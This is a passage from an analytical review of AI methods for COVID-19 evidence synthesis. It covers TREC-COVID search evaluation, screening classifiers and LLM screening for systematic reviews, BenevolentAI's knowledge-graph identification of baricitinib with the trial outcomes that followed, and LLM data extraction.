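Three groups judged the articles. Seventeen professional indexers from the National Library of Medicine each agreed to judge up to 100 articles a week. Ten medical students helped in the early rounds, when the pandemic had interrupted their hospital training. Later, the Allen Institute for AI paid for another 40 people with medical or biomedical degrees, who judged up to 1,000 articles each. At 50 articles an hour, an assessor has 72 seconds per article, and the organisers did not require anyone to read the whole text.

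Only one person judged each paper for a given topic. This is normal in search evaluation, but it means that it is not known how often two assessors would have disagreed. Sometimes several people shared a topic and may have applied different standards. Some assessors also told Voorhees and colleagues that they might have judged earlier papers differently after learning more as the science changed, but the organisers did not redo those judgements.

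No one studied people using the systems. Roberts and colleagues say a user study would have been difficult during the pandemic because the most suitable users were busy with COVID-19. They acknowledge that they don't know whether a higher score on any of their measures would have made a noticeable difference to a doctor or scientist.

The most important limit for research synthesis is how relevance was defined. The assessors graded an article as relevant if it answered the topic's question on its own and partially relevant if it answered part of it, but they did not grade whether the answer was likely to be right. A small study without a control group and a large randomised trial could both earn the top grade, even if they reached opposite conclusions. For the topic on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, the assessors labelled 543 papers as fully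 relevant, and a search engine could have listed the ten weakest of them first and still earned a perfect score.

Relevance feedback has the same limit, because it learns to find more papers like those the assessors accepted. The organisers did not claim otherwise. In a systematic review, reviewers assess quality in a separate step after search and screening. But a doctor who reads only the first few results skips that step, and a TREC-COVID score does not show whether those results are safe to rely on.

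### Language models and the same test in 2025 and 2026

TREC-COVID has remained in use since the pandemic. It is part of BEIR, a set of collections for testing how well a search method handles different subjects. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 re-ranking methods, mostly by having them reorder the first 100 papers that BM25 found. NDCG@10 on TREC-COVID was 0.70 for a BERT model, 0.81 for the larger T5 model, and 0.85 for a re-ranker built on Meta's Llama 2. It is a coincidence that the last figure is almost the same as the top score in Round 5, because the 2020 run used feedback and was scored only on papers that nobody had judged before.

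Language models can also improve the first stage. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) tested ways of using GPT-4.1 to rewrite queries for BM25. On the COVID-19 collection, adding keywords to the query gave the best NDCG@10. The study suggests that a broad range of biomedical terms is especially useful there. In 2020, LitCovid's developers had to supply synonyms themselves.

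High scores are now hard to interpret because the questions and judgements have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen them in training. Abdallah and colleagues built a new test from queries that could not have been in the models' training data before May 2025. Re-rankers based on language models did best on the familiar collections, but their performance on the new queries varied. The models that find the candidates may also have inflated scores, because some developers train them on BEIR collections, as *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) notes.

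The other problem makes good systems look worse than they are. New models find relevant documents that the assessors never judged because no earlier system had found them, and those documents count as errors. *Rank1* (2025) checked this on a web-search collection from 2019. Of the unjudged documents that its 14-billion-parameter model had ranked highly, 86.8% were relevant. The study also found many similar faults in BEIR and concluded that these older tests can no longer distinguish between the best re-rankers. A small difference between two current systems on TREC-COVID is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

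### Search by agents

The newer systems are agents that write a query, read the results, follow citations and search again, much as people did in the manual runs of 2020. Researchers usually test them on recall, which TREC-COVID could not measure well. On *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test on computer science topics, agents did better than a single search, but the best system's first 100 results contained only 31% of the relevant papers, and all its results together contained 35%.

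*TaxoBench* (2026) asked agents to find the papers that experts had cited. OpenAI's o3, the best of seven, found 21%. In a repeat with three newer agents, the figure reached 25%, mostly because the agents listed more papers, which lowered their precision. Models released after these tests, in the autumn of 2026, may do better, but the gap is large, since a review that included only a quarter of the eligible studies would not be usable.

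Part of the shortfall may come from judging searches against human reference lists. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that these lists are an unreliable standard because people cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as to credit software. An agent that leaves out such a paper has not necessarily searched badly. A system built for the same study reads a full paper, writes queries and follows citations. It found about ten times the share of cited papers that an ordinary search did.

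Keyword ranking is still competitive inside these agents. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, gave one agent a choice of search tools over 200,000 scientific papers, and BM25 did about 30% better than search tools based on language models. They explain that current agents tend to write short keyword queries, which suit BM25. But *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) found that every agent it tested on general web questions answered more accurately with a neural search tool than with BM25. Developers who build an agent for scientific literature therefore have reason to test both tools on questions from their own field.

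## Screening studies for reviews

A search with high recall leaves reviewers with thousands of records, most of which are usually ineligible. A text classifier can discard some of these before anyone reads them. Two overlapping teams in Britain did this with the COVID-19 literature, one for a Cochrane register of studies and the other for a living map. Both measured how much work they saved and how many eligible studies the classifier wrongly discarded.

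### How a screening classifier works

A screening classifier computes a score for each record from the words in its title and abstract. Reviewers choose a threshold, discard the records that score below it and screen the rest as usual. A low threshold loses few eligible studies but saves little work.

Cochrane already had a procedure for building such programs from its work on a classifier for randomised trials. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, describe three stages, each with its own set of records:

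1. Training. The program learned word weights from 280,620 records that volunteers had labelled as trials or as something else.
2. Calibration. The developers scored 49,025 other records, which specialists had checked against the full papers, and chose the threshold that kept 99% of the trials.
3. Validation. They ran the finished classifier on 44,007 records of studies that Cochrane reviews had included. It missed 224 of them, or 0.5%.

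Many developers split a single collection at random into training and test records. Thomas and colleagues point out that such a test can't show how well a program will work on records from other sources. Their own classifier missed older records more often than recent ones.

Cochrane's information retrieval specialists asked for the 99% target and told the developers to prioritize it over saving work. The developers also sent every record with an abstract shorter than 400 characters to a person, because the classifier had too little text to assess.

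### The Cochrane COVID-19 Study Classifier

Cochrane's COVID-19 register listed studies of people and left out commentaries. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built to reduce the screening. It used logistic regression, a simple method that here gave weights to short phrases as well as single words. The team trained it on 59,513 records that people had screened between March and mid-October 2020, then calibrated it on 16,123 records from the next six weeks. A threshold of 7 on a scale of 0 to 100 kept just over 99% of the eligible records.

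The test used 4,722 records from 4 to 19 January 2021, which people had also screened:

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for people to screen | 2,285 | 1,299 | 3,584 |
| Discarded | 25 | 1,113 | 1,138 |
| Total | 2,310 | 2,412 | 4,722 |

The classifier achieved 98.9% recall and removed 24.1% of the records. That percentage covers all 1,138 discards, although the study's abstract puts it beside the 1,113 correct exclusions. At 30 seconds a record, removing the discarded records would have saved about nine and a half hours of screening over 16 days.

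The published scores also show what other thresholds would have done to the same records:

| Threshold | Records discarded | Eligible records lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,138 (24%) | 25 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 1,371 (29%) | 33 | 98.6% |
| 20 | 1,829 (39%) | 96 | 95.8% |
| 30 | 2,083 (44%) | 162 | 93.0% |

At a threshold of 7, the classifier lost one eligible study for every 46 records it discarded. Raising the threshold to 20 would have discarded another 691 records, including 71 eligible studies, or about one in ten.

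Cochrane began using the classifier in late January 2021, and it reduced screening by 20–25% in practice. The team also used the scores to decide which of the remaining records to screen first, but this worked less well. Records with high scores were nearly always eligible, but they were often observational studies rather than the treatment studies the team wanted first. Most of the training examples had been observational, and the scores reflected how closely a record resembled a typical eligible study, not how important it was.

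### The 25 lost studies

Twelve of the 25 lost records had a title but no abstract. The classifier missed 4.2% of the 285 eligible title-only records in the test set, compared with 0.6% of eligible records with abstracts. The earlier trial classifier would have left title-only records for people to screen. Doing the same here would have nearly halved the losses, but these records are slow to screen by hand because someone often has to look up more information.

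Three of the lost records were studies of virus mutations. Shemilt and colleagues think the training data probably contained no such studies. The data ended in October 2020, two months before British authorities announced the Alpha variant. The program's weights reflected what researchers wrote about in the first months of the pandemic, and it had never linked the new subject's vocabulary to eligible studies.

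Computer scientists call such a change in the incoming material "drift", and an overall recall figure can hide it. If the January records had included ten eligible studies of mutations, missing three of them would mean a recall of 70% on that subject, but overall recall would still be 98.9%. The published results do not give the real number of mutation studies in the test set, so they cannot show how badly the classifier did on the subject. Shemilt and colleagues recommend retraining, recalibrating and retesting at intervals, each time on records from three consecutive periods. Their own test covered only 16 days, about a month after the calibration period, and gives little indication of how the classifier would have performed by the summer.

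The register was gaining about 4,600 new studies a month. At the 1.1% loss rate found in the test, the classifier would have lost about 50 of these a month, or 600 a year. The true number was probably lower, because some of the 4,600 may have come from trial registers, whose records did not go through the classifier, and four of the 25 records lost in the test were only corrections or replies to studies already in the register. None of the 25 reported the results of a randomised trial, and most were observational studies of the pandemic's wider effects on health services or particular groups. Reviews of those wider effects were therefore at more risk than reviews of drug treatments, which would have lost little.

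### Why the saving was small

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, give a formula for the share of records that a screening program removes:

share removed = specificity × (1 − P) + (1 − recall) × P

In the January test, the share of records that were eligible (P) was 48.9%. The program correctly discarded 1,113 of the 2,412 ineligible records, a specificity of 46.1%. It therefore removed 0.461 × 0.511 + 0.011 × 0.489, or 24.1%, of all records.

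Specificity had been almost the same in the calibration records, at 45.8%, but only 37.2% of those records were eligible, and the classifier removed 29.1% of all the records. It removed a smaller share in January because fewer of the records were ineligible, not because it had become worse at recognising them. Even a perfect classifier could have removed only 51% of the January records, because people still had to process the eligible ones. In an ordinary review, where about 3% of records are eligible, a program with the same recall and specificity would remove about 45%.

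### The UK living map

The UK Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the living map, which researchers in London and York updated every week. The map held 52,355 records by the end of April 2021. As the literature grew, the time needed to search two databases and remove duplicates rose from three or four hours a week to one or two days.

Shemilt, Arno and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of Microsoft Academic Graph with machine learning for automated study identification*, compared eight ways of doing this work. The conventional method was to search Medline and Embase, two medical databases, and have people screen everything. The main alternative was to search only Microsoft Academic Graph, the free index that later closed. The researchers simulated each method on records from four weeks in June and July 2020. These are six of the eight:

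| Database | Screening | Recall | Eligible records gained or lost | Hours of work | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medline and Embase | People screen everything | 83% | – | 234 | – |
| Medline and Embase | Classifier | 79% | −167 | 150 | −£2,532 |
| Medline and Embase | Classifier, ranking and weekly limit | 79% | −194 | 147 | −£2,632 |
| Microsoft | People screen everything | 99% | +678 | 185 | −£1,488 |
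| Microsoft | Classifier | 94% | +469 | 169 | −£1,963 |
| Microsoft | Classifier, ranking and weekly limit | 94% | +469 | 129 | −£3,179 |

"Ranking" means that people screened the highest-scoring records first, while the program updated the order from their decisions. The weekly limit was 1,500 records.

The team adopted a version of the last method, which found 469 more eligible records than the conventional one and cost £3,179 less. The abstract gives this as a weekly saving, but it is more likely the total for the four-week study, or about £800 a week. If the hours in the table cover all four weeks, people spent about a minute and a half on each record. If the hours are weekly, they spent over six minutes, which is less plausible.

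All of the gain in recall came from the new database. Adding the classifier lost eligible records with either source, 209 of them in the Microsoft version. The team accepted this loss deliberately by setting the threshold to keep 95% of eligible records rather than Cochrane's 99%. Nearly half of the cost saving also came from the change of database, because nobody had to remove duplicates between Medline and Embase.

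The comparison depends on several assumptions. The researchers could not include a program they later used to pick new records from the index. They also assumed that half of the records found in both Microsoft's index and the older databases would be eligible. The eligible share matters because ineligible records take up places within the weekly limit of 1,500, and anyone who stops there never sees the rest. Shemilt and colleagues calculated that the last method would find more studies than the conventional one only if at least 61% of the screened records were eligible. At 55%, it would have found 335 fewer. In live use, the average was 65% and later 68%, but it varied sharply from week to week.

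The evaluators also ran the map and had developed its software, and their calculation excluded the cost of building and maintaining the new tools. However, they screened only 1,500 of the 4,917 records from their Microsoft search, so they probably underestimated how many studies the conventional search had missed.

The larger database also made foreign-language research available, but the classifier filtered some of it out. A quarter of those 1,500 records had no English in the title or abstract, and many of them were eligible. In live use the classifier gave such records low scores, so the system discarded them or put them at the end of the queue. The team planned to translate them before scoring.

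### Screening by language models

Cochrane trained its classifier on seven months of human decisions, but a recent language model needs no labelled examples. A reviewer gives the model the eligibility criteria, titles and abstracts, and asks for a decision on each record. A team facing a new disease could therefore start automated screening on the day of its first search.

In the best reported results, recall and specificity were both at least 95%. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that also handles later steps of a review, on 32,357 records from five reviews. Its recall was 96.7% and its specificity 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested models on 790 records from a Cochrane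 review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. When they submitted 100 records at a time, GPT-5 had a recall of 97% and a specificity of 98%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100% and 95%.

Models also do well when the criterion is simple. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025), a GPT model screened one month of PubMed records for randomised trials. It kept 1,080 records, including all 210 trials. Cochrane's standard search filter kept about twice as many records and missed one trial.

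Results are worse when eligibility is a matter of interpretation. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, tested models during their own review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Many papers measure eye movements without examining how other people interpret them, and the title and abstract do not always show whether a paper does. When GPT-5.4 received the 1,131 records in batches, it found 82–83% of the eligible studies, about as many as either the lead reviewer or a team of four trained assistants. Gemini 3.1 found 84%, but it kept 57% of the records for full reading, while the others kept 42–45%. True recall may have been lower for all of them, because the researchers read the full text only of records that at least one of certain screeners had kept, so an eligible study that all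 of those screeners rejected was not counted as a miss.

The same researchers ran GPT-5.4 twice with identical instructions. The two runs found almost the same number of eligible studies but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87% but left more records to read. A trained logistic regression, by contrast, always gives the same record the same score.

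### Whether the models had already seen the answers

As with TREC-COVID, a model may have seen the right answers in training, because a published review lists the studies it included. Fagerberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their test review first appeared online in 2024, and GPT-5's training data ran to October 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to January 2025.

Developers can also tune their prompts to the test records. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers who ran the tests did not report fixing the set of test records before they refined the prompt.

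Models have scored lower on reviews they were less likely to have seen in training, but other differences could explain this. The gaze review was unpublished, so no model could have memorised its decisions, but its criteria were also unusually hard to apply. Adam and colleagues used four reviews published after their models' training ended, and found an average recall of 83.6% and a specificity of 36.6%. But their models were older and freely available, and many of their 515 prompts deliberately left out the eligibility criteria. To separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, researchers would have to test one model on similar reviews published before and after its training data ends.

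Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, come closer to a fair test of a strong model. They took the 25 newest suitable Cochrane reviews as of May 2025, most of which GPT-5 had probably not seen in their final form, and had it rank 144,120 abstracts by likelihood of inclusion. It placed 79% of the main study reports in the top 15%. But a reviewer working down the ranking would have had to read 89% of all abstracts before reaching the last main report. The researchers could not explain why some included studies ranked so low.

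### Choosing between the methods

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight new models with seven older ones by correlating the models' decisions with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average correlation rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, and scores varied more between reviews than between models. A model's high average on other people's reviews is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a new one, so a team needs to check the model against a sample of its own records that people have screened. A second model is a limited safeguard because the models mostly agreed with one another and may share mistakes.

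Few researchers have compared language models with the older classifiers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) found no such comparison among 222 studies published up to early 2025, and only nine of the studies measured time or work saved. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) has since tested both on six reviews. On average, a small Llama model matched the 86% recall reported for a single human reviewer but discarded fewer of the ineligible records. Logistic regression had lower recall than the human reviewer but discarded more of the ineligible records. The Llama model was much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the comparison does not settle which method is better now.

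Cochrane's 99% rule requires higher recall from software than a single reviewer achieves, although reviews normally use two reviewers. *Evaluating large language models for literature screening*, by Jakovljevic, Simniceanu and colleagues, found several language-model methods with recall above 95% but none that consistently reached 99%. This is partly because a model that answers only "include" or "exclude" has no threshold for reviewers to lower. Reviewers could instead ask the model for a score and calibrate the threshold on records they have already screened, as Cochrane did in 2020.

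Cochrane is now testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, alongside ordinary human work in 10 to 15 updates of its reviews. Because the reviewers make their decisions during the study, the tools can't have learned those decisions from a published review. Under the screening rule in Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the researchers will drop a tool if its recall is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. They will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much the results vary. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

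## Extracting data and proposing drugs

After choosing the eligible studies, reviewers copy the facts they need from each paper into a table. In 2020, many teams tried to automate this step. Some went beyond systematic review by linking facts from different papers to propose existing drugs as treatments for COVID-19.

### Open questions and fixed tables

In its second round, the Kaggle contest turned to data extraction and replaced its open questions, whose answers had been hard to compare, with tables. The experts who designed the tables needed medical knowledge, because contestants would extract only the data the columns specified. For example, the table on risk factors had to include measures of severity and death, according to Wang and Lo.

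Tables are easier to judge because they consist of small claims. An assessor can check one cell, such as an incubation period of 2 to 14 days, against the paper it came from, and compare two entries cell by cell. Other researchers also reused the tables as training data for question-answering software. But the organisers had to know in advance what kind of answer they wanted, which is easier for incubation periods than for possible treatments.

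Some contestants were also frustrated by the first round. Dobolyi, Meyers and Goldfrank, who had entered the contest themselves, wrote *Can Text Mining Create New Knowledge About COVID-19?* for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The paper reviews the entries on treatments. They point out that the official criteria did not include whether an entry would be useful to anyone, and they could not tell how the judges had checked the winner's answers. None of the entries they looked through included an experiment to test its own reliability. They also doubted that question-answering tools suit people who are new to a subject. Someone who asks how deadly the virus is may want the risk to an infected child but get the death rate among all confirmed cases, which could be a hundred times higher.

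Dobolyi and colleagues then tested their own entry against a human-written survey of nine treatments. The program's main results missed four of them, two of which never appeared in the preprints it had searched. The winning entry searched the full collection but missed blood plasma and drugs that block interleukin-6, an inflammatory protein. They concluded that paying graduate students to read the papers might be more reliable for now.

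The winning entry also listed heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because it searched for chemicals in general as well as names on a drug list. The survey did not mention heparin, so scoring the entry against the survey would have given it no credit for finding the drug. A reference list can show what a tool has missed, but someone has to assess anything new that the tool proposes.

### How a knowledge graph proposes a drug

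A knowledge graph is a network of facts. Its nodes are entities, such as drugs, proteins and diseases, and its links are relations between them, such as "inhibits" or "causes". Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. Software finds the names of entities in the text of papers.
2. It matches each name to an entry in a database, so that "ACE2" and "angiotensin-converting enzyme 2" become the same node.
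3. It extracts relations. The simplest method links any two entities that appear in the same sentence or paragraph. A stricter one looks for a subject, a verb and an object.
4. The developers merge the results with databases that experts have compiled by hand.

The graph can suggest a relation that no single paper reports. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a protein, and another reports that a virus needs that protein to enter cells, the drug may hinder the virus. Researchers call this literature-based discovery. According to Chen and colleagues, most COVID-19 work of this kind relied on entities appearing together, and they doubt that such a simple model can capture the complexity of biology.

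Counting shared paragraphs favours well-known proteins, which appear alongside almost everything. A common correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI = log [ P(both) / (P(first) × P(second)) ]

Suppose that 1,000 of a million paragraphs are about viral entry. Protein A appears in 2,000 of the million, including 50 about viral entry. Chance alone would produce 2, so the ratio is 25. Protein B appears in 100,000 paragraphs, including 100 about viral entry. Chance alone would also produce 100, so its ratio is 1 and its PMI is 0. Only protein A is associated with viral entry, even though protein B appears in more of the paragraphs about it.

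A high PMI does not show causation. People with diabetes are at higher risk of severe COVID-19, and many take metformin, so papers will mention metformin and severe illness together even if the drug is harmless. Software can also miss a negation, as when a poorly written rule extracts "drug reduces viral load" from "the drug did not reduce viral load". A graph based only on shared paragraphs does not record negation at all, so every report that a drug has failed strengthens the link between the drug and the disease.

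The third common error is matching a name to the wrong entity. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores of 80–85% for existing tools that identify entities, and over 90% when the tools only have to sort them into broad categories. Gene names are especially ambiguous. A likely example appears in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), which describes how the London company BenevolentAI used its knowledge graph to look for a treatment. The paper lists the ten human proteins with the most links to the new virus. ACE2, the virus's main point of entry into cells, comes first, and CDSN, a protein of the outer skin, comes second. CDSN is also called "S protein", a common name for the coronavirus spike, so the software probably matched mentions of the spike to CDSN.

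### BenevolentAI's search

BenevolentAI had built its graph to discover new drugs. The graph combined dozens of databases with relations extracted from papers, and nearly 20% of its links came from the papers alone. In January 2020 it held little about coronaviruses, so the company's scientists first ran recent coronavirus papers through their software, which added about 40,000 links. They then worked as follows:

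1. They asked the graph for the human proteins most associated with the virus. It returned 556, and they mapped the interactions between them.
2. They searched the literature for proteins that appeared in the same paragraphs as terms for viral entry, and kept those that were also in the first network. One small cluster was involved in endocytosis, the process by which a cell engulfs material from outside. The scientists hypothesised that blocking it would reduce infection.
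3. They added more proteins related to endocytosis, then others related to inflammation, because an overactive immune response was harming the sickest patients.
4. They asked for approved drugs that act both on one of 31 endocytosis proteins and on one of 75 inflammation proteins. The graph returned 16.

CDSN was not among the 31 endocytosis proteins, so the probable mix-up seems to have done no harm at this stage.

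The scientists chose among the 16 by ordinary pharmacology. They asked whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug into the blood to block AAK1, an enzyme that helps control endocytosis. A drug often works less well in living cells than in a test tube, so they allowed for that too. The following figures, in nanomoles per litre, come from their data:

| Drug | Needed in a test tube | Loss of potency in cells | Needed in cells | Peak in blood at a normal dose |
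|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 | 2–5 times | 26–66 | 68 |
| Sunitinib | 11 | 1–5 times | 11–55 | 8 |
| Fedratinib | 35 | 30–100 times | 1,040–3,470 | 170 |

Only baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, reached a sufficient level, and only just. Smith and colleagues admit that the method was "not very accurate". The scientists also had to consider whether baricitinib might make the infection worse, a risk the query did not cover. The drug blocks the JAK enzymes, which carry inflammatory signals but also help the body fight viruses. They judged that it was unlikely to worsen the infection, partly because patients who died of SARS in 2003 had shown strong activity in that part of the immune system.

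The search took 48 hours, and the company published its recommendation in February 2020. The software made it possible to search a huge literature quickly, but people chose the mechanism, decided to target inflammation as well, and picked the drug. Smith and colleagues say so themselves, and warn that users may steer such a search towards biology they already understand.

Their account may also be tidier than the real search. They all worked for BenevolentAI and wrote it in 2021, after the first trials had succeeded. According to the review *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, the company first described baricitinib as a way to stop the virus entering cells. In a second article, it re-examined the approved drugs for both antiviral and anti-inflammatory effects and shortlisted baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib.

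### What the trials found

Three large randomised trials tested baricitinib in hospital patients. Kalil, Patterson and colleagues (2021) report one of them, ACTT-2, in *Baricitinib plus Remdesivir for Hospitalized Adults with Covid-19*. All patients received the antiviral remdesivir, and half also received baricitinib. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight without. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask, it was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 without. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of baricitinib in November 2020, partly because of this trial.

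Baricitinib's manufacturer sponsored the second trial, COV-BARRIER. Its report, *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib*, shows that the trial missed its main target. Illness progressed to high-flow oxygen, ventilation or death in 27.8% of patients on baricitinib and 30.5% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 62 patients given baricitinib died, compared with 100 given placebo, in groups of almost equal size.

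The third and largest trial was part of RECOVERY, a British programme that tested many treatments. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) compared baricitinib plus usual care with usual care alone. By then, 95% of the patients were taking steroids, which RECOVERY had shown to save lives.

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days, baricitinib | Died within 28 days, control | Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) |
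|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | 0.65 (0.39–1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% | 0.57 (0.41–0.78) |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% | 0.87 (0.77–0.99) |

A ratio below 1 favours baricitinib, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. ACTT-2's interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the drug saves lives, although Smith and colleagues cite its 35% reduction in deaths without giving the interval. RECOVERY found fewer deaths with baricitinib, but the benefit was much smaller than in COV-BARRIER. By COV-BARRIER's figures, treating 20 patients prevented one death. With a 13% reduction in RECOVERY's control death rate, preventing one death would require treating about 56 patients.

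Abani and colleagues also pooled RECOVERY with the eight earlier trials of JAK inhibitors. The estimate from those eight alone was 43% fewer deaths. Adding RECOVERY, which contributed 1,060 of the 1,485 deaths, lowered it to 20%, with an interval of 11% to 28%. Small early trials often exaggerate a benefit. Better care by 2021 may also explain the lower estimate, but the drug's effect in RECOVERY was similar whether or not patients were taking steroids.

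The trials confirmed that baricitinib works, but not that it works for the reason BenevolentAI gave. Doctors already knew that it reduced inflammation, and none of the trials separately tested the company's more original idea, that it would also keep the virus out of cells. Smith and colleagues cite evidence for this antiviral effect from small clusters of human cells grown in a laboratory. They also note that in ACTT-4, where all patients took remdesivir, baricitinib did no better than the steroid dexamethasone, whereas in COV-BARRIER it helped patients who were mostly on steroids but not remdesivir. They speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect made the difference when remdesivir was absent. This comparison is weak evidence because ACTT-4 replaced the steroid with baricitinib, while COV-BARRIER added baricitinib to it.

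Doctors might also have tested a JAK inhibitor without any AI. Two of the nine pooled trials used tofacitinib, a related arthritis drug that was not among BenevolentAI's 16 candidates.

### One success among many proposals

Other teams published long lists of candidate drugs. Smith and colleagues describe another knowledge graph, which proposed 41 approved drugs. By mid-2021, steroids on that list had shown some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. As far as Smith and colleagues knew, no randomised trial had tested the rest against COVID-19. Nobody can calculate a success rate for such a list, because most of the drugs on it were never tested in COVID-19 patients.

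Researchers often judged drug-ranking methods by testing the proposed drugs in cells. Gysi and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2021) ranked 6,340 drugs with several network and machine-learning methods. No single method was reliable on all their tests, so they combined the rankings. They reported that 62% of the top-ranked drugs they tested in human cells reduced infection, compared with 0.8% in unguided screening. This is good evidence that the ranking could predict laboratory results, but much weaker evidence that any of the drugs would help a patient.

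Results in cells can mislead when a drug slows the virus through a side effect on the cells. Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*, noticed that many apparently antiviral drugs were similar molecules, fairly fatty and positively charged, although they acted on different targets in the body. Such molecules can accumulate inside cells and disrupt how the cells process fats, which is called phospholipidosis. The virus depends on the same processes, so it grows poorly in the affected cells.

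The team tested 16 drugs at six concentrations and found that the more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the less virus remained. They then examined 310 hits from 12 laboratory screens. About 60% had the suspect chemical properties, and 34% also closely resembled drugs known to cause phospholipidosis. Finally, they gave four of the most potent such drugs to infected mice. The drugs reached high concentrations in the lungs but had little effect on the amount of virus, whereas remdesivir cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

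Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute this explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*, arguing that the results depend on the type of cell. They point out that chloroquine fails in Calu-3, a line of human lung cells, while the antidepressant fluoxetine works both in Calu-3 and in slices of human lung. If they are right, the drugs do not all work in the same way. Either way, success in one type of cell is weak evidence that a drug will help patients. The 310 hits came from laboratory screens rather than from AI, but the problem also affects any algorithm trained or tested on such results.

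How much baricitinib's success shows about the method depends on how likely it was to happen by chance. Suppose that 2% of the approved drugs that seem plausible would reduce COVID-19 deaths. A list of 41 drugs picked at random from the plausible ones would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.98⁴¹) of including at least one effective drug, so one success on a long list is poor evidence that the method works. Baricitinib's success is considerably stronger evidence, because BenevolentAI named it as its best choice before any trial had begun, and a single random pick would succeed only 2% of the time. But people remember baricitinib because it worked. If 50 teams had each named one drug at random, the chance that at least one was right would have been 64%.

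A fair test would record every team's first choice of drug in advance and then run trials of them all. Nobody did this in 2020. In *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, Hazra and Anandaram (2026) find that most studies in the field still concentrate on prediction scores and rankings. They recommend checking that a drug acts on its target in the right direction and at a dose that patients can take. BenevolentAI's scientists did a rough dose check by hand.

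### Data extraction by language models

Language models have made it much easier to automate the more routine task of extracting data from papers into a table. A reviewer can now give a model the paper and a definition of each column, and ask for each value along with the sentence or table it came from. But researchers have tested extraction less than screening. Harasgama and colleagues reviewed 222 studies, of which 58 covered extraction and 137 covered screening of titles and abstracts. Few of the 222 tested a tool in a real review.

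Some of the best reported results come from otto-SR, whose developers published their tests in 2025. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the human reviewers in the same study. In two days, the developers used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which they estimated would have taken people about 12 years of work. In a typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies and found two that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

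These results are impressive, but the test was easier than a new review because Cochrane's reviewers had already chosen the questions and the criteria. The models may also have seen the published reviews in training. If the low human score is typical, many published reviews contain serious errors. But Cochrane's own reviewers may be more careful than the people in the test, in which case the comparison overstates the software's advantage. The three changed results could come from studies that Cochrane had missed or from the system's own mistakes, and someone has to check the papers to find out which.

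High accuracy per field can still leave many rows with errors. If a table has ten fields for each study, each field is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a whole row is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a review of 20 studies, about eight rows would contain at least one error. Under the same assumptions, 49% of rows would be fully correct at otto-SR's per-field accuracy of 93.1%, and 10% at the human reviewers' 79.7%. A system would need about 99% accuracy per field to get 90% of rows fully right.

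Real errors are not independent, because a badly scanned paper may spoil a whole row and leave the others intact. If each row has ten fields and 95% of fields are accurate, the share of perfect rows could range from 50%, if no row has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors fill entire rows. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone how many studies to recheck.

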